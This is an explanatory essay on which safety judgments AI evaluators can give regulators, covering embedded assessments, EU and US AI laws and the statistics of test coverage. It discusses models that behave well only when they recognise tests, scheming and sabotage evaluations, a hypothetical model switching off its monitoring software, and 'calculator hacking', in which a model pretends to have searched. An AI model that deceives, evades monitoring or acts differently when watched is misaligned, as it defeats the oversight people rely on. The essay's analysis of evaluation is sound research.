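# Safety questions AI evaluators should decline to answer for regulators

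## AI evaluators, regulators and the ways of not answering

An AI evaluator is a private or public organisation, other than the developer, that tests an AI model or reviews the developer's safety claims. Evaluators try to get models to help with weapons, break into computer systems or deceive the people they work for, and then report what happened. Regulators rely on these reports because they would otherwise have to trust the developer's own account. Eventually, a regulator will ask an evaluator whether a model is safe.

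Regulators sometimes ask safety questions that no test can answer as worded. Evaluators can handle such questions case by case, as they mostly do now, or publish in advance a list of judgments they will not give to anyone. Older professions, including accountancy and forensic science, have tried both approaches.

### Three questions in one word

"Safe" conflates what the tests measured, how large the remaining risk is, and whether that risk is worth bearing. Suppose, for example, that an evaluator gives a model 200 simulated office tasks, each with a chance to switch off the software that monitors it, and the model does so in 4 of them. The evaluator has measured a rate of 2 percent for that version of the model in those tasks.

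To turn the rate into a risk, the evaluator has to know how often the model will have such a chance in real use, whether it will behave as it did in the test, and what happens afterwards. The test measured only the 2 percent rate, so any figures for the rest are assumptions. Suppose the model has 10,000 chances a year and behaves as it did in the test, which would mean 200 attempts. If a second layer of monitoring caught 95 percent of them, ten would get through, but if it caught only half, 100 would.

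Nobody has yet said whether ten failures a year is too many. That depends on how much harm one failure does and who suffers it, how useful the model is, and what people would use instead. Judging whether a remaining risk is worth bearing is an acceptability decision, which is separate from estimating the size of the risk. At present developers mostly make this decision themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, describes a process in which a developer first tests whether a model crosses a danger threshold, such as giving substantial help with developing biological or chemical weapons. If it does, the developer adds safeguards and then judges whether the residual risk is acceptable for further training or release. Outside assessors may check the tests and the reasoning. A regulator could take over the decision, or a law could fix the limit in advance. But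 skill at testing models gives an evaluator no special standing to say how much risk the public should bear.

### Who the evaluators are

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. It is funded mainly by donations, including from the UK AI Security Institute. It has taken no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, though the companies give it large amounts of free model use. A small part of its income comes from a contract to give technical help to the European AI Office, which oversees the most general AI models in the European Union and is one of the bodies most likely to ask METR whether a model is safe.

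Apollo Research focuses on scheming, which it defines in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) as AI models covertly subverting their developers in pursuit of unintended goals. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, Apollo tested it for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage and compared it with earlier OpenAI models, according to the list of system cards on Apollo's *Scheming research* page. Apollo also offers a monitoring product.

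The other two main evaluators, the UK AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Department of Commerce, are government bodies funded by taxpayers. Both were originally called "AI Safety Institutes", and OpenAI uses those names in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), a set of company replies about safety practice. OpenAI wrote that it had worked with both institutes, METR, Apollo and a third private laboratory, and that it had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates.

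AI companies used to grant this kind of access as a favour. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR asked people not to think of it as having "audited" OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. That early work consisted of informal pilots or research collaborations. METR did it under non-disclosure agreements, with no right to share its findings outside the companies, and without the access that a proper evaluation needs.

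By early 2026 the terms of access had improved. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR work with their most capable internal models. METR could also read the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts.

### Assessors inside the companies

In September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies called for slower development and proposed, as a first step, letting outside evaluators work inside their companies with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic began with the consulting firm Accenture. It conceded in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report, and that nobody had settled how to fund them. Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, though it said in the same announcement that pooled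 or government money would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

METR followed on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) listed what the company looks for in an evaluator, including holding no equity in the company it evaluates, and announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team's six members have company equipment and can use internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

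Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed how much that exception can matter. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research, and was free to state its overall conclusions about risk. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help rival developers. METR used its right to disclose the redactions, adding a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A regulator who reads the report therefore learns METR's conclusions and gets some idea of what evidence is missing, but cannot fully check the reasoning. METR added that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

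OpenAI's tighter arrangements came in mid-November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research laboratory) and Goodfire (which studies the internal workings of models). Apollo is sending six people for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will examine whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses its models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will first search OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own monitors may have missed.

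*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's account of the conditions on publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so.

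Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, that covers the tests OpenAI uses to catch deception and manipulation in its models. Transluce takes no fee, but OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and desks. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for further access, and Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. The staff will see at least one model that exists only inside OpenAI, but the agreement bars them from publishing results about any such model. The full findings go to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee. A regulator who has just the public report will therefore see results only for released models, whatever Transluce has learned about the others.

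Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive, and Transluce wrote that its own access was not comparable. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that OpenAI had not kept the promise.

### What assurance needs

The regulator wants assurance, which is a professional's stated conclusion, meant to raise other people's confidence in a claim that someone else has made. Accountants provide it when they sign an opinion on a company's accounts. To give it, a professional needs suitable criteria, which are standards clear, complete and measurable enough that competent people applying them would reach similar conclusions. For example, two competent testers checking the claim that a model refuses at least 99 percent of a fixed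 set of requests for weapon recipes would get much the same figure if they used the same scoring rules. But they could disagree completely about whether the model is "safe" without either having made a mistake.

AI evaluation has few useful criteria. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that, without technical standards, assessors design their studies differently and their results are hard to compare. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, argues that the science does not yet support talk of "auditing" AI companies. Companies do not make structured safety claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. There is also no settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and when a model does well on a company's own tests, it is hard to tell whether training taught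 it to game them.

One response is to grade how much assurance an audit provides. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels, from a time-limited audit of a single system to continuous checking strict enough to rule out serious deception by the developer. At the lower levels, the auditor takes more of what the company provides on trust. In January 2026 they placed the best existing practice at the lowest level and considered the top two levels not yet feasible. They also want every finding to state its assumptions and to lapse when those fail, since a small change to a model or its surrounding software can make a sound conclusion misleading within days or weeks. This would help a regulator weigh evaluators' answers, but evaluators still could not determine by measurement what is acceptable.

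### Four ways of not answering

An evaluator that cannot support an answer to a question has several options. One is to refuse the engagement, for example when a developer offers three days with a model and no right to publish.

An evaluator can take the job and then issue a disclaimer of opinion, a formal statement that it reaches no conclusion, with the reason. Often the reason is a scope limitation, meaning the evaluator lacked the access, time or evidence to reach one. Apollo's decision to give no formal assessment of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 is an example.

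An evaluator can answer a narrower question instead. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. This answer, which covers one kind of risk at one date, is an example of a substitute statement, a narrower answer that a professional can support and offers in place of the one they decline to give. It also shows that the three questions overlap in practice, because calling a risk "low" estimates its size but also hints at a verdict.

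An evaluator can also answer and state the limits of its answer. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) began their METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by telling readers that it was fairly light and rested solely on Anthropic's internal report. They also disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any part of the text, but had cut nothing.

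If an evaluator refuses an engagement, there may be no public trace that anyone asked. A disclaimer at least gives a reason, and if the reason is missing access, a regulator with the power to demand access can do so. A narrower answer is more useful than either, provided that nobody mistakes it for an answer to the broader question. Stated limits are the most likely to get lost, because an official who repeats that a risk is "low" can easily leave out the paragraph about what the evaluator did not see.

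An evaluator can decline to answer in any of these ways one report at a time, but then it has to make each decision while it depends on the developer for access and sometimes for money. Outsiders will also treat a refusal as information about the model, and wonder what the evaluator found that kept it from calling this one safe.

A list of declined judgments is a published statement of the conclusions that an evaluator or a profession will not give, whoever asks. American accountants adopted a rule of this kind for assurances that a company is solvent. If an evaluator's list rules out calling any model safe, nobody can infer anything about a particular model from its refusal, since it would have refused for any other. The developer also has less to gain from pressing the evaluator. It can still go opinion shopping, which means replacing a professional who will not sign with one who will,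 unless rival evaluators keep to the same list. Brundage and colleagues want standardised terms of engagement partly to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors.

A list of questions that an evaluator will decline to answer may become outdated as methods improve. An evaluator could also make its list too broad and use it to avoid hard questions that it is able to answer. But a narrow list makes refusals to answer questions that aren't on it more informative. Suppose an evaluator has announced that it will never call any model safe, but regularly measures how often monitoring software catches sabotage. If it then declines to report that figure for one model, the regulator has good reason to ask why.

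## What AI laws in Europe and the United States ask evaluators to say

Under the AI laws now in force, evaluators mostly report what they measured or whether a developer followed the rules. None of the main laws requires an outside evaluator to declare a model safe. A bill in the US Congress would come close by requiring licensed private evaluators to judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks.

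An evaluator can check whether a developer published a safety policy and ran the tests listed in it. But if a rule requires "adequate" safeguards, nobody can tell whether the developer complied without first deciding how much risk is acceptable.

### The European Union

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to test general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and fine their developers. The European Commission's *Article 92* (2026) gives the current text of the EU AI Act provision that allows the testing. The Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model to check whether the developer has met its obligations, if the information the developer supplied is not enough to tell. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm from the most capable models, especially after an alert from the Act's panel of independent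 scientists. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do both kinds of evaluation.

Under the procedure in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can demand as much access as the developer's own employees have, and can make the developer switch off logs that would show what the testers did. Before appointing an expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. It would therefore have to consider the agreements under which METR and Apollo work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but these would not automatically rule out either evaluator.

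Neither text prescribes a form for the experts' findings. An expert could hand over test results and leave the conclusions to the AI Office, or agree to state whether the developer has complied. An expert who wants to avoid certain judgments would have to settle that with the Commission before accepting the appointment.

If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission decides how to respond. Article 93 of the Act lets it require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is prima facie evidence that the developer has broken the Act.

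Developers, however, are the first to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary, but following it is one way to show compliance with the AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, a developer defines measurable risk tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and explains how it will use them to judge whether a risk is acceptable. The developer must leave a safety margin and may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. It then sends the AI Office a report that justifies the decision and lists the conditions that would invalidate the justification.

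The developer must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or a proper search has found nobody suitable. The Code does not require these evaluators to say whether the risk is acceptable, so an evaluator can decline to call a model safe without putting the developer in breach. The developer attaches the evaluators' reports as far as confidentiality allows, and explains whether and how their input affected its decision.

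This division of labour could break down if the Commission later appointed an expert to check compliance. The expert could establish that a developer had set its tiers, run its tests and applied its margin. But an expert who signed a general statement that the developer "complied" would also be answering the separate question of whether the margin was wide enough.

### State disclosure laws

American states began by regulating what developers publish. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If a developer of such models has over $500 million in annual revenue, it must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk, including how it uses third parties to assess the risk and the safeguards. The law defines catastrophic risk, roughly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to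 more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

When the developer releases a new model, it must summarise its risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though it can lawfully say that none did. The penalties apply to the developer and can reach $1 million per violation. Violations include, for example, failing to follow its framework or misleading the public about the risk.

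The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Every large developer would therefore have had to decide, under threat of penalties, whether a model's risk was acceptable. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul replaced the ban with disclosure duties close to California's. New York's duties take effect in January 2027. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists the act and the amending law as enacted, along with SB 315 in Illinois. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, the Illinois law differs mainly in requiring independent third-party audits.

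### California's registered auditors

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. Both concern audits of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that OpenAI supported the laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them, arguing that California was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing.

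From January 2029 only registered auditors may carry out these audits. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the rules for their reports. An auditor must give the scope of the audit, the results and the evidence for them, and suggest remedies for deficiencies where appropriate. It must say whether the company has implemented and followed its own safety protocols. It must also describe the audit's limitations, including anything within the scope that it did not assess and any material gaps in its evidence or access. The auditor must sign a statement that it conducted the audit as the law requires.

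By signing, the auditor vouches for the audit, and it can do so without any opinion on whether the model is safe. An evaluator that lacked access to part of a system could say so in the report and still comply. Licensed accountants may follow their profession's attestation standards instead, so their rules on when to withhold a conclusion would apply to some AI audits. An auditor that breaks the law can lose its registration, and the state can refer the case to the Attorney General.

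SB 813 requires California's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating some auditors as "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), a higher status for those with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, under which developers do not have to hire an IVO and the state does not endorse any model. A developer may pay an IVO at market rates, but the payment terms may not depend on the result of the assessment.

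### What a certificate is worth in court

Some supporters of private certification want it to protect developers from lawsuits. The policy writer Dean Ball proposed the strongest version in Hyperdimensional's *Putting Private Governance into Action*. A state would license private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers about once a year against them. Participation would be voluntary, and certified developers would be exempt from all tort liability in that state, so people harmed by their models could not sue them for damages.

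The amendment history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early version of the bill offered less than this. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. To certify models, an organisation would have needed a plan that "ensures acceptable mitigation of risk" from them. The legislature removed the presumption before passing the bill. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

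Other states are at different stages:

- **Connecticut** enacted a pilot in spring 2026 under which its consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Their certificates would help companies in court without shielding them entirely, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay that the Institute for Law & AI also published.
- **Ohio** has a bill to license organisations that verify the "safety and risk mitigation" of AI models and applications, as Maisva (2026), in *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis*, explains. BillTrack50 (2026) describes a presumption against liability for verified systems, and gives the bill's last action as its referral to a committee in February.
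- **Minnesota** has a licensing bill too, while **Virginia** has so far only ordered a study.

If a certificate creates a presumption of reasonable care, developers will want it to say simply "verified", because a careful account of what the verifier could not test would help their lawyers much less. California's final wording reduces this incentive, because a judge or jury can read the whole audit and decide how much weight to give it.

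### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. LegiScan lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If it passed, it would block states from imposing their own auditing and transparency rules for catastrophic AI risk, and would largely displace SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law.

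The bill would give outsiders two jobs. One is to audit whether a developer has followed its own published safety framework. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a third party to do this every year. An auditor could answer much of this compliance question from the company's records.

Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to retain an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes the IVO's task as an ongoing assessment of whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk,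 given the probability and magnitude of each.

No test can settle that. Suppose an IVO estimates that the chance of a model contributing to an attack that kills 1,000 people is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year. The expected toll is then between 0.01 deaths and one death a year, a hundredfold range. The IVO would next have to estimate the model's benefits, which might include faster drug research and cheaper software, and decide how much of them would justify the deaths. The bill's definition provides no method for weighing benefits against deaths.

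The licensing rules make this a yes-or-no question. The government can license an IVO only if it finds every element of the IVO's plan adequate to ensure that the models the IVO assesses reach the acceptable level. If a model the IVO verified later turns out to fall short, the government must revoke the licence unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make.

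It is unclear what would happen to an IVO that issued a disclaimer of opinion. It could argue that the ground for revocation does not apply because it never "verified" the model. But it would struggle to use the defence, because stating that it reached no conclusion does not identify a failure or recommend a correction. The government might also decide that an IVO that regularly reached no conclusion was not doing its job. The bill leaves the minimum requirements for assessments to regulation, so the Commerce Department could address this by letting IVOs report the size of each risk and the strength of the safeguards, and weighing the benefits itself.

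An IVO that determined that a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" would also have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, at first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. The developer could demand an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

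According to a summary from Rep. Obernolte's office, the sponsors' June discussion draft would have made IVOs immune from claims for losses caused by models they had audited. The summary of the July bill from Rep. Trahan's office lists no such immunity, and no legal protection for developers who pass an assessment.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has circulated a rival draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models. An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to report it within 72 hours of completing its assessment. The listed risks are biological weapons, cyberattacks and models escaping their developers' control,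 with thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage.

An evaluator's finding would have less effect than under the FRONTIER Act. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that the Commerce Department could not block a model itself and would have to make its own case to a federal court. The court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators, and it would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. A judge would therefore decide whether the model was acceptable.

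Leaving that decision to a court relieves evaluators of some pressure, but the draft does little to make their work reliable. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom Hashim quotes, expects auditors to compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs promised to revise the draft's language on overriding state laws and suggested that future proposals would address some of the other problems.

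### The questions sorted

| Rule and status | Who answers | Question | Type | Safety verdict from an evaluator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 (in force) | AI Office or its experts | Has the developer met its obligations? What systemic risks does the model pose? | Compliance and measurement | Not required; no set form |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Developer, with outside tests | Are the systemic risks acceptable? | Acceptability for the developer, measurement for evaluators | No |
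| California SB 53 (in force) and New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developer | How do you assess and manage catastrophic risk? | Disclosure of measurements and methods | No |
| California AB 1405 (registration from 2029) | Registered auditor | Does the company have the controls that state law requires, and does it follow its own protocols? | Compliance | No |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit (pending) | Third-party auditor | Did the developer follow its framework? | Compliance | No |
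| FRONTIER Act, ongoing assessment (pending) | Licensed IVO | Do the safeguards ensure that benefits outweigh catastrophic risk? | Acceptability | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, 72-hour reports (neither enacted) | IVO or registered evaluator | Does the model pose an imminent catastrophic risk? | Estimate of risk, with a threshold | Only when the evaluator finds danger |

Under the 72-hour duty, an evaluator that sees a model give working instructions for a weapon can report that danger without ruling out every other one. If it finds nothing, it does not have to certify that there is no danger, although the public may well take its silence to mean that. An evaluator that published a list of judgments it declines to make would need to word the list so that it could still report dangers. For example, it could say "We do not declare models safe", but saying "we do not give opinions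 on whether a risk is serious" would conflict with the duty.

### Who should choose the verifier

Supporters of private verification argue that legislators and agencies understand frontier AI less well than the companies building it, and that rules written in advance cannot keep up with the technology. They say private verifiers are closer to the work, and that competition should push them to improve their methods. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, a nonprofit that drafted model legislation for private verification, argues that the bill holds competing verifiers to one public standard and lets the government revoke a licence when a verifier's work is poor.

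This is a good argument for letting outsiders choose the tests, but it does not show that they should also decide what risk is acceptable. Revoking a verifier's licence is also a slow check when the failures are catastrophes. A lenient verifier could keep its licence for years because nothing had gone wrong yet.

In the AI Frontiers essay, the Institute for Law & AI objects that developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them, so a verifier with high standards risks losing clients. California's law and Anthropic's draft both forbid fees that depend on the result, but a disappointed developer could still shop for a more favourable opinion the following year. The FRONTIER Act goes further, with licensing, conflict-of-interest rules, disclosure of funding and an annual report to Congress on the verifiers' independence, but the developer would still pick its own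 IVO.

The essay proposes mandatory liability insurance instead, so that whoever assesses the risk loses money if they understate it. An insurer also doesn't need to call a model safe, because it can express its judgment as a price. But insurers normally set prices from past claims, and there are none for a kind of catastrophe that has never happened. If the policy capped payouts, the insurer would also have little reason to care about losses above the cap, which include the worst outcomes.

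## Why tests cannot show that a model is safe or will never deceive

When a regulator asks whether a model will ever deceive its users, the answer depends on every conversation the model will have, but the evaluator has seen only those in its tests. A single case of deception in the tests is enough to answer yes. If there are none, the evaluator can calculate an upper limit on how often the model deceives, but that limit is always above zero and depends on assumptions that often fail.

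### What ten thousand clean tests rule out

Suppose a model deceives in a fraction p of its conversations, and an evaluator runs n independent tests that resemble those conversations. The chance that the model deceives in none of the tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the evaluator finds no deception, the usual way to limit how large p could still be is to rule out any value that would have produced this result less than 5 percent of the time. The largest remaining value solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so the upper limit on p at 95 percent confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

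For large n, p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small, so np ≈ 3. Medical researchers use the rule when a drug trial finds no cases of a suspected side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for such researchers, warns that finding no cases does not show that the drug never causes the effect.

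With 10,000 clean tests, the upper limit on the deception rate is 0.03 percent. If people use the model 100 million times a day, that limit allows for up to 30,000 deceptions a day, though the true number may be far lower or even zero. To bring the limit down to one deception a day, the evaluator would need about 300 million clean tests, and even then could not guarantee that the model will never deceive.

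Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the same reasoning to public sets of harmful requests. One widely used set, AdvBench, has 520 prompts. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts would have a 59 percent chance of a perfect score on a set of that size. Kaur does not conclude that such tests are worthless. Tests of ordinary size are poor at ruling out rare failures but good at ruling out common ones. If a model failed once in 100 prompts, for example, a test with 299 prompts would have a 95 percent chance of catching it.

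An evaluator can try to get below the 3/n limit by using more than pass-or-fail results. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour, then extrapolates from the riskiest queries to a much larger number of uses. This could usefully estimate rates too low to measure directly, but only if future queries resemble the tested ones and the trend among the riskiest queries continues. Even then, a forecast of a low rate does not show that the model will never produce the behaviour.

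### Models that recognise tests

So far, we have treated each clean test as a fair sample of what the model does in real use. This assumption can fail if the model can tell that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test will produce clean results on those tests even if it behaves badly in real use.

Suppose the model recognises a fraction r of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other n(1 − r) tests carry any information about what it does when it takes a situation to be real. The upper limit therefore rises to about 3/(n(1 − r)). For 10,000 clean tests and 100 million uses a day, it works out as follows:

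| Share of tests recognised (r) | Informative tests | Upper limit on deception rate | Deceptions a day not excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 0.06% | 60,000 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 3% | 3 million |
| 1 | 0 | None | Any number |

If r is 1, running more tests of the same kind does not help.

Nobody knows r for any current model, and the available measurements vary widely. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI gave transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to separate copies of the same model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copies labelled 98.9 to 100 percent of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38 percent of real conversations. Tests were often recognizable by their format, such as a question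 that looked like one from an exam.

Setting r = 0.99 in the formula on this evidence would be too pessimistic, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. In the alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly that it was being tested in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of samples, depending on the group of tests. In real use, the figure was 0.018 percent. But these figures may be too low. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

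A model may recognise a test and still behave as it normally would, in which case the result is still valid. The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. When Anthropic suppressed signs of test awareness inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model in some cases became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. By contrast, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing explicit thoughts about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of openly available reasoning models. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models showed a compliance gap above 1 percent.

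These results are reassuring about large changes in behaviour but less so about rare deception, because a 1 percent gap is more than 30 times the 0.03 percent limit the evaluator was trying to establish. A study could find "no meaningful effect" and still miss an effect big enough to make that limit wrong.

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may also behave worse in a test because it detects that its actions in a simulation will have no consequences. A model may also react differently to a test of its abilities than to a test of its safety. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) separates the two and warns that the overall share of test-aware responses can change while the part that matters for safety does not. A single r is therefore a simplification, but it is enough to show how quickly the guarantee weakens.

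Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise. *Investigating models for misalignment*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a simulated workplace for coding agents. When AISI ran real tasks through it, models could not reliably tell the results from real use. But when asked, they could still distinguish alignment tests from ordinary work by the tasks themselves. This will be hard to fix, because to find out whether a model will deceive, an evaluator has to put it in situations where deception would benefit it, and those are unusual in ordinary work.

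AISI tested three Claude models and found no sabotage of safety research, though two of them often refused some of the tasks. It added that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that its tests might not detect this.

### How the assumptions fail

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent, that they represent real use, and that everyone agrees on what counts as deception.

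Tests are rarely independent, because test writers tend to produce many versions of one scenario, and a model that passes one version will probably pass the next. Under a standard correction that Kaur gives, 10,000 prompts in groups of 25, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, carry about as much information as 2,900 independent prompts. This raises the upper limit from 0.03 to roughly 0.1 percent. When an expert adjusts each attempt based on the last, Kaur counts the whole campaign as a single trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts.

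Published results often omit the information readers need to make such corrections. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined near-zero failure rates reported by AI developers and found that one of OpenAI's came from repeated attempts at a single task. Without the number of trials and the rounding rule, readers cannot tell whether a reported "0%" means there were no failures.

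Unrepresentative tests are a bigger problem, because passing every test on one kind of input puts no limit on how often a model fails on another. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a customer who drives a self-driving car in a snowy region, although its makers hardly tested it in snow. Suppose a model always fails when its input contains some trigger, which appears in one test input in 100,000 but in one real input in ten. An evaluator who runs 10,000 tests has a 90 percent chance of never seeing the trigger, although the model will fail in a tenth of its real uses. Srivastava proves that no analysis of the test results alone can reliably estimate the risk from such models. The proof concerns the worst case and does not show that ordinary training produces models like this.

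Developers can make tests more like real use by replaying past conversations. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, cut them off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. In these tests, the new model showed signs of test awareness about as rarely as in real use. The predicted rates of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release.

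The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was much further off. It concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They traced most of the error to differences between the replay system and the real one, which engineers may be able to fix.

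Calculator hacking also shows why the definition of deception matters. One evaluator might count it as deception because it gives users a false impression, while another might count only false statements that contradict the model's own reasoning. The two could report different deception rates from the same transcripts.

Even if they agreed, the grader, whether a person or another AI model, would still have to spot the deceptions. If it catches only half of them, the upper limit doubles again. If a model recognises half its tests and the grader misses half its deceptions, the grader could find no deception in 10,000 tests and the model could still deceive 120,000 times a day.

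### Why "safe" is harder still

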